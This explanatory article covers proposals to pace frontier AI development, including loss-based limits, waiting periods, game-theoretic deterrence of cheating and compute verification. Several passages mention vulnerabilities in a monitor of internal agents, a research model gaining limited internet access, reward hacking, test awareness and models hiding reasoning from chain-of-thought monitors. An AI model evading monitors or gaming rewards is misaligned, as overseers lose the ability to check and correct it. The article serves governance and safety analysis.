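
There is no sign that shared oversight has slowed AI development. Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than OpenAI has, and METR estimates that Anthropic's research was moving at about twice its earlier pace. But METR's data end in October, only weeks after the embedded evaluators arrived, which is too soon to show much of an effect. The evaluators can warn and publish, but the companies still decide when to release a model.

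The evidence on safety is slightly better. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use. If it has, it has improved the kind of safeguard that might catch the next swarm, but METR hasn't verified the patches. Nobody has shown that accidents have become rarer, and AI companies haven't counted them for long enough to tell.

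Evaluators also have trouble keeping up. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models from mid-July, 16 weeks earlier, may have crossed the early warning threshold. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it once would have in about 32. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will end in January 2027 and Apollo's four months in the spring, so it will be months before anyone can judge whether the new assessors have changed what the company does.

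## Agreed limits on the pace of AI development

Outside evaluators could keep up more easily if models improved more slowly. To limit the pace by agreement, companies need to choose what to measure, set a level that no model may exceed, decide what they must achieve before raising it, and let someone check that they comply.

Suppose two pizza shops agree not to promise delivery in under 20 minutes until every rider has passed a braking test. The test is the milestone that lifts the limit, and anyone with a watch can check whether the shops are keeping to it. Without the milestone, the owners would have less reason to train their riders, and nobody would know when the limit should end. AI companies have not yet agreed on how to check whether they are keeping to a limit on the pace of development.

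### From the July statement to a proposed law

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. The list had 1,171 names at one count and 1,386 at another, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

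In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. The first step of his plan is to use embedded evaluators, who would make it possible to check later promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. The last step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

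Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that afternoon, and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain) or an election stunt.

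On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes several of them in more detail.

1. Developers assess the risks of their commercial models.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test and audit the models.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
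5. The law blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security have improved to match.

Only the speed limit and the capability thresholds would slow development directly. Amodei still thinks that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

### What pretraining loss measures

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's and New York's AI laws already misses some frontier models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks better training methods might let a developer stay at the frontier without ever exceeding this threshold in one training run, even if it did not slow its research. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, but developers using better methods could eventually stay below that too.

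On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of the model itself. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. To measure its pretraining loss, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. Then they take an average:

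loss = average of −ln(*p*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. With a probability of 50% each time, the loss would be 0.69, and with 40% it would be 0.92. Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's title, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other.

OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month had 0.732. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 48% for the unreleased model.

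Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.70 to 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old rate.

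The acceleration may be partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the trend.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of bad behavior.

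This milestone suits the measure. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. A limit on loss would therefore hold back the kind of progress that makes today's monitors less useful while researchers look for a replacement.

Loss also has practical advantages. It summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, and it remains informative even after models can answer every question on ordinary tests. Developers can measure it before the next stage of training, when a model may learn to do dangerous things.

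But companies can't directly compare their models' loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models both give the word "unlikely" a 25% chance of coming next. The model that treats it as a single token has a loss of 1.39 on that word, while the one that splits it into "un" and "likely" averages half that per token, although it is no better at predicting the word.

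Measuring loss per letter instead of per token would remove this difference. Everyone would also have to use the same test text, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could set up a shared test fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

### Similar loss, very different models

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki's proposal on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses. He welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

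The most obvious limitation of loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage that follows pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a finished model's scores on many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (机器之心 and Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
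|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(Each company uses its own test text and units, so Claude's lower losses don't mean that these models were better than OpenAI's.)

The three Sonnet models came out between June 2024 and February 2025. Their losses were nearly identical, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a limit on loss would have missed nine months' worth of progress across the Sonnet models and about 19 months' worth from GPT-4o to o3.

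A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss shows the least a model is likely to be capable of, but not the most, so a model with a higher loss may still be capable.

Pachocki recognized this problem himself and proposed using other measurements alongside loss. But a limit that covers only pretraining might not work for long. Larsen and colleagues think companies could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. These models could then probably build still smarter ones without crossing the limit.

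### Getting around a limit on loss

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse. They could, for example, change how pretraining ends, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers pay for the abilities that a capability index measures, not for low loss, so a company that wanted a lower index score would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

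Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Auditors could read the training code, or briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, they might struggle to tell whether a company had changed its training method to evade the limit or because the new method was better.

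The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe. Companies might use smaller pretrained models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for it, and if one of them awards points incorrectly, a model can learn to earn points instead of doing what people want.

As evidence, Kaplan published automated test results for misaligned behavior in four recent Claude models that had similar later training. Lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest pretrained model of the four, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of test awareness, which may have improved its behavior.

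These scores don't settle the question, because Kaplan's argument is about two equally capable models, one with more pretraining and one with more reinforcement learning, and the four Claude models also differ in capability. More pretraining has its own risk, since a stronger pretrained model can hide more of its reasoning. Kaplan accepts this, and says Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning better than earlier models could. But he thinks monitoring models can improve too, so he considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater danger.

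### Improvements saved for later

A company that has reached the limit can still look for better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the unused improvements an overhang. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also raised this problem.

If a limit holds models at their current level for a year while research continues at its usual speed, a company can put a year's improvements into one model when the limit ends. People get an extra year to prepare, but then face a sudden jump without the experience they would have gained from the models in between. A company that breaks the agreement, or a thief who steals the new methods, can make the same jump earlier.

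Larsen and colleagues still favor the limit, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Raising the limit gradually would also make the burst smaller. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. That restriction would be harder to check, because people can come up with new methods without a data center.

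### Measuring the research instead of the model

In September, Anthropic named three measures that don't depend on a model's test scores: the share of research that AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company uses its computing power. These relate more directly than test scores do to the underlying worry that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow.

These measures are also harder to define. If an AI agent plans and runs an experiment that a researcher approves in a minute, the AI has done nearly all the work, but a person made the decision. METR found at Anthropic that staff estimates aren't much help. Outsiders also need access to the records, and Anthropic has already dropped one planned check of its computing power.

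Under Kaplan's December proposal, companies would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results for models that outsiders can't use.

A waiting period avoids much of this measurement problem, because it requires only counting days and a rule about which models it covers. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

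At present, a 14-day wait would slow research very little, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model speeds up research by 10%, using the old one for another 14 days loses less than a day and a half of progress. The wait would matter much more if AI could build its own successor in a day. A company could then go through at most about 24 generations a year instead of 365, or about four with a 90-day wait. The wait is therefore mainly a safeguard against runaway self-improvement.

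### What the companies have done since September

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. Axios reported that the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August, almost a month before Amodei's first essay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

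A leading company can stop for a week or two, fix something and carry on. But OpenAI made both decisions to pause on its own, and neither pause held its models below an agreed level. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new flagship models that autumn, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

A company can release new models without breaking a promise to slow down, since it may have begun work on them before making the promise. Anthropic's internal models give a better idea of its current pace. Its September model scored 181.8 on the company's capability index, and its November model scored 186.3. That is a gain of 4.5 points in about two months, compared with 2.3 at Epoch AI's average rate. The scores are uncertain by a point or two, and some of the work predates September, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

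Anthropic has since made a larger sacrifice, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

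The delay partly answers Sacks's dare, although outsiders know the original date only from Anthropic. It also applies to a future model, while the company keeps using the powerful one it finished in November. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons.

### Slowing from very fast to fast

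On 20 November, METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it. In its earlier results, the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment.

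If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If pacing stretched the doubling time to six months, it would grow fourfold in a year, which few people would call slow. The eightfold improvement would take 18 months instead of 12, giving safety researchers six more months to prepare for it. The best argument for Amodei's claim that progress will still seem fast is that the starting speed is so high that even a large cut leaves a lot of progress.

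The argument assumes that AI is speeding up its own development, which not everyone accepts. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup may therefore be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, only later. If so, full recursive self-improvement could be further away than METR's estimate suggests, and an agreement is less urgent.

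Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining has improved too. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 in November. It fell about 1.7 times as fast in the second period, and loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Larger models might explain part of the faster decline.

### Using the extra time

Amodei thinks today's models are worth the extra study, but companies still have to assign people to do it. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This reassignment is better evidence of serious intent than the delay alone, because it also takes people away from the work that creates an overhang.

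In its update, METR reported that it had asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. If AI speeds up work that a computer can check, such as coding, more than work that needs judgment, safety research may fall behind even if companies give it plenty of computing power. Pacing would give safety researchers the extra months they need.

Someone also has to decide when the time has been well spent. Anthropic will judge for itself whether it is ready in January, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who would decide whether developers had reached his milestone. A company that is losing customers will be tempted to decide that it has reached the milestone. Karpf objects to leaving such decisions to the industry, and wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

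### Patients who have to wait

Delay can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a six-week delay in AI development postpones all of that benefit by six weeks, then about 700,000 more people will die.

The estimate of 700,000 deaths is probably far too high for a delay of one model, since clinical trials and manufacturing take years and companies can use existing models in the meantime. But even if it were right, the delay could be worth it. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of human extinction by one in 12,000 would save roughly as many lives on average. People's view of the trade will depend on whether they think the danger is real and six weeks of safety work would reduce it.

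### When the others catch up

A common limit lets trailing companies catch up. If the leader reaches it in January, a rival three months behind reaches it in April, and the leader loses its advantage. When the limit rises, both companies start from the same point. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers who know each other's capabilities cut safety the most when those capabilities are equal. Raising the limit in small steps would leave developers less to gain from each increase, but common safety rules would still have to apply between steps.

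A leader might accept this if the danger is great enough, but it will not want to help its rivals catch up even faster. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses 12 days later.

Developers outside the agreement wouldn't have to stop at the limit. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company delayed by six weeks and Chinese companies didn't, the delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead.

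## Detecting and punishing breaches

A company that has agreed to slow down can break the agreement in secret. Its rivals may learn of this only months later, when it releases a better model.

Developers who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach by going back to racing, which they couldn't do in the one-shot race over safety tests. That threat deters cheating only if the other developers find out soon enough.

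### How soon a breach must come to light

Suppose two developers have agreed to hold back. Each gets a payoff of *R* in every month that both do so. A developer that secretly races while its rival holds back gets more, *T* a month. The rival finds out after *k* months, the detection lag. From then on, both race openly and each gets *P* a month, which is less than *R*.

Each developer gives next month's payoff a weight of *d*, between 0 and 1, compared with the same payoff now. This is partly impatience. In AI it is probably more the chance that someone will have won the race by then, or that the agreement will have stopped mattering for some other reason. Adding up all future months gives:

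- Holding back: *R*/(1 − *d*)
- Cheating: [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ, which rearranges to

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains each month until it is discovered, and the bottom is how much worse off it is each month afterward than if it were still cheating undetected.

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the fraction is one half. If *d* is 0.9, then *d*ᵏ is 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven, so the rival has to discover the breach within about six months. If *d* is 0.8, the rival has about three months.

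Faster progress raises *T*, because a secret head start is worth more when each month brings more progress, and lowers *d*, because the race is more likely to end soon. Both changes make holding back less attractive. The table shows the longest lag, in whole months, at which holding back is still the better choice.

| | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ***T* = 5** | 6 months | 3 months |
| ***T* = 9** | 2 months | 1 month |

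So an agreement that works with inspections every quarter could fail a year later simply because AI had sped up.

These payoffs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The formula also assumes that a developer caught cheating returns to an even race with its rival. If the head start is decisive, the cheater keeps a payoff above *R* permanently, and the threat of a race does not deter it. Patience then makes cheating more attractive, because a patient developer puts more weight on a permanent win. Inspectors would have to find the breach before the lead became decisive, however much the parties cared about the future.

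People also don't follow the formula closely. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew would cooperate until they defected and then never cooperate again. Only 1–3% always chose as the theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. A company with a strategy department may calculate better than a student, but the cutoffs in the table are probably much less sharp in practice.

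### What companies declare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs: checking the computing that a party declares, and making sure that it isn't doing any more in secret. The need to protect sensitive information complicates both jobs. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would show each side that the other is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe.

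The cheapest way to detect breaches is to ask companies what they are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. He argues that nearly every pacing rule needs these audited reports, even a rule that doesn't mention computing power. For example, a company that promises to wait 60 days before using a new model in its own research could break the promise by using chips the auditors don't know about.

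In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe records in which a company would log each job's chip type, hours used, model, data and who ran it. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it. They admit that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. With additional audits, they think the error could be kept to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company limited to 20% could use 26% without being caught, which is 30% more than it had agreed to.

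Companies could start making declarations now, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. A declaration alone catches few cheats, but it gives an inspector a specific claim to test. Rivals can learn something about a company's priorities from the totals, but they would learn far more from the job records, so only the auditors should see those.

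### Registers and inspections

A chip register lists who owns each AI chip and where it is. It shows whether chips have gone missing, but not what the remaining chips are being used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that governments could set one up in less than a year. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips and a secret data center can look like an ordinary one.

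Chips already in use are harder to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI found the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million are spread among smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with access to sales records should do much better.

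Some owners won't register their chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore includes black-market monitoring and sting operations against people who try to trade unregistered chips.

Inspectors can check a register of chips by visiting data centers, counting a random sample of the chips and leaving cameras to show whether any chips are moved. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with existing technology, but politically difficult because companies and armies would have to let foreigners in. A register reveals how much computing power a country has and where an enemy could bomb it. Inspectors might also see how a company connects its chips, and they might see its code and models if they look at what the chips are running.

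Checking that a data center is switched off is much easier than checking that it is doing only what the rules allow. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that governments wanting to halt training now would probably have to switch the data centers off and check on them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on. Such tools matter a great deal for pacing, which is appealing because companies can keep serving customers and doing permitted research. Without them, governments that distrust each other may find a full stop easier to agree on than a slowdown.

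### Electricity and network traffic

A chip draws power in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers customers' questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured this with a coil that senses the current flowing to the chip. A program learned the patterns of permitted work from recordings of the chip idling and answering questions, then raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, although Kimpson tried five ways of disguising the training.

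The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data center with monitors on 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. A worse weakness is that if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are making the first recordings, the program can learn to treat training as normal and never raise an alarm.

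Current measurements reveal little about the model itself. Inspectors could learn more by tapping the cables between chips, but this could also let them copy the model. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that both sides have vetted. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment for existing chips that would analyze everything on site, so that no confidential data leaves the building, even in encrypted form. This equipment would still depend on guards and inspectors to make sure it is wired correctly.

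A simpler measure is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links would be fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the groups to train a large model together. An inspector could check the wiring without seeing any code.

Electricity use can also reveal an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A cheating developer could therefore spread its training over many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that a site with only 16 H100s would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. It would use that power day and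 night, whereas most businesses close in the evening, so a utility could easily find the site if it had its own meter.

Utilities have detected hidden electricity use before. In British Columbia, secret cannabis farms were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 chips and their cooling. The utility compared the power entering each neighborhood with the power customers there paid for, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

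A cheat would do better to hide its chips behind the meter of a factory that uses far more electricity. Parshall thinks inspectors would then often have to visit sites in person, making about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors do now, some 30,000 a year. That is expensive but possible in a country that cooperates. It would not help much if the government itself were cheating and ran the electricity company. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

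Parshall aims to find hidden sites within about two years because a longer training run isn't worth starting. A competitor who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it before it finished. This figure assumes that an agreement has already slowed progress. At the current rates Parshall gives, with hardware improving by 37% a year and methods threefold a year, the same formula yields less than nine months, even before counting growth in spending. Here too, faster AI progress requires faster detection, although a cheat in a hurry also needs more chips at once, which makes the site easier to see.

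### Checks built into chips

Chips could in principle provide evidence of how and where they are used. A chip might keep a protected log of what it has run, or prove its location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. They also pose the hardest security problems, because each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another machine impersonate that chip.

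In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. Two years later, David (in Somerville) still says the technical tools are not ready to use. A separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with an existing chip, might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install in sufficient numbers.

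Whoever designs the chip could hide a back door in it that might expose the model weights, an AI company's most valuable secret. China would have to trust chips designed in America, or vice versa.

### Insiders

A large training run needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report a breach. Whistleblowers can reveal almost anything, including a hidden site or a false declaration. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, but can't say how well the programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. The researchers want reports to be confidential and narrow in scope, so that a whistleblower can expose a breach without publishing a company's methods.

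Relying on insiders to report breaches may become less effective just when it is most needed. If AI agents do most of the research, fewer people have to know about a secret project.

A detection method can be useful even if it might miss a breach in a given month. With *T* = 5 and *d* = 0.9, holding back still pays if the chance of discovery is at least one in nine (about 11%) each month. If *d* is 0.8 instead, the chance must be at least 25%. Three independent methods that each have a 5% chance of finding a breach in a given month have a 14% chance together, which is enough when *d* is 0.9 but not when it is 0.8. Baker and colleagues recommend several layers of verification because methods can be combined in this way, though layers that depend on the same inspectors or chips can fail together.

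### Training runs under 10²⁶ operations

All methods that count chips or operations depend on dangerous models needing a lot of computing power. Yet by Anthropic's account, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

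The figure makes hidden training look easier. Parshall calculated that a run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, which a satellite could find. A run of 10²⁶ would take a tenth of that, or about 2,000 chips and 3 megawatts, well below what satellites reliably detect. (Parshall assumes that the chips never stop and run very efficiently. With more ordinary efficiency it might take 4,000 chips, which is still too few.)

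Regulators can also learn little from a count of operations about better training methods, or about the many experiments that lead to them, since each experiment may be tiny. McCandlish said the 10²⁶ threshold had kept the Hugging Face attack outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

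Anthropic's preferred threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But Parshall calculates that a run just above that threshold needs only about 200 chips over two years, so inspectors would have to track far more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail, while tracking new chips from the factory remains much more effective.

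backslashN took the disclosure as very bad news for treaties based on computing power. One proposal, called Plan A, would publish improvements in training methods on the assumption that inspectors could watch every site big enough to use them. That assumption is now much shakier. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, pointed out that "most" models doesn't mean all. Anthropic's largest models may have used several times 10²⁶, and if the most dangerous abilities appear only in models like those, counting still buys time. It buys less each year, because methods keep improving.

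### Uranium and anthrax

Nuclear safeguards are the best precedent for detecting breaches by counting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure, seal and film it. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. It bases its targets for detecting a loss on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. It aims to notice a loss of separated plutonium within a month, spent reactor fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year.

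An AI agreement could copy this rule by most often inspecting the sites that could do the most damage in the shortest time. But the computing needed for a given AI model shrinks every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can also be copied, so inspectors checking an owner's inventory after a theft would find nothing missing.

Even nuclear inspectors have missed cheating when they counted only what a country declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site and found its declared material in order, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there. The IAEA then sought the right to visit undeclared places and take dust samples, which can show what a building has been used for.

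The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can hide the scale of a breach for years when there are no inspectors. The treaty, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for checking that they comply. The Soviet Union, one of the three countries that looked after the treaty's documents, secretly expanded its weapons program until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned the scale of the program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president admitted the program existed in 1992.

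By then the breach had lasted 17 years. With the payoffs used above, even a very patient party, with *d* at 0.99 a month, would be deterred only if it expected to be discovered within six years. The case is also a reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone, since almost nobody in an enormous program spoke to outsiders for over a decade. A Soviet scientist risked far more by speaking out than an employee in California would, but an AI agreement would also have to work in countries where speaking out is dangerous.

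Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system for biological weapons. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and its own defense laboratories. AI companies could make the same two arguments against inspection. Inspectors could track AI chips much as they track uranium, because the chips can be counted and few factories can make them. The companies' methods would be harder to track because, like germs, they are easy to hide and reproduce.

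### Who would punish a breach?

In the formula, the only punishment is a return to open racing, which cuts the honest party's payoff from 3 to 1 along with the cheat's and makes everyone less safe. So a cheat may guess that its victims would rather forgive it and sign a new agreement. A penalty that falls only on the cheat is more believable.

Suppose the cheat also has to pay a fine of *F* when the others catch it. The condition becomes

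*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/[*T* − *P* + (1 − *d*)*F*]

With *T* = 5 and a fine of 20, the others have ten months instead of six to discover the breach when *d* = 0.9, and six months instead of three when *d* = 0.8. So heavy penalties can partly make up for slow detection. But a fine of 20 is nearly seven months of the payoff from holding back. If that payoff were revenue, the fine would be about $22 billion for OpenAI, while the state laws in California and New York allow fines of about $1 million for a first offense.

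Besides fining an offender, a regulator could make it stop training for as long as it had cheated, or forbid it to use the model it had built. These penalties would remove much of the head start the company gained by cheating, though its researchers would keep what they learned. A government could also block sales of new chips to the offender, which would be quick and painful because so few companies make them.

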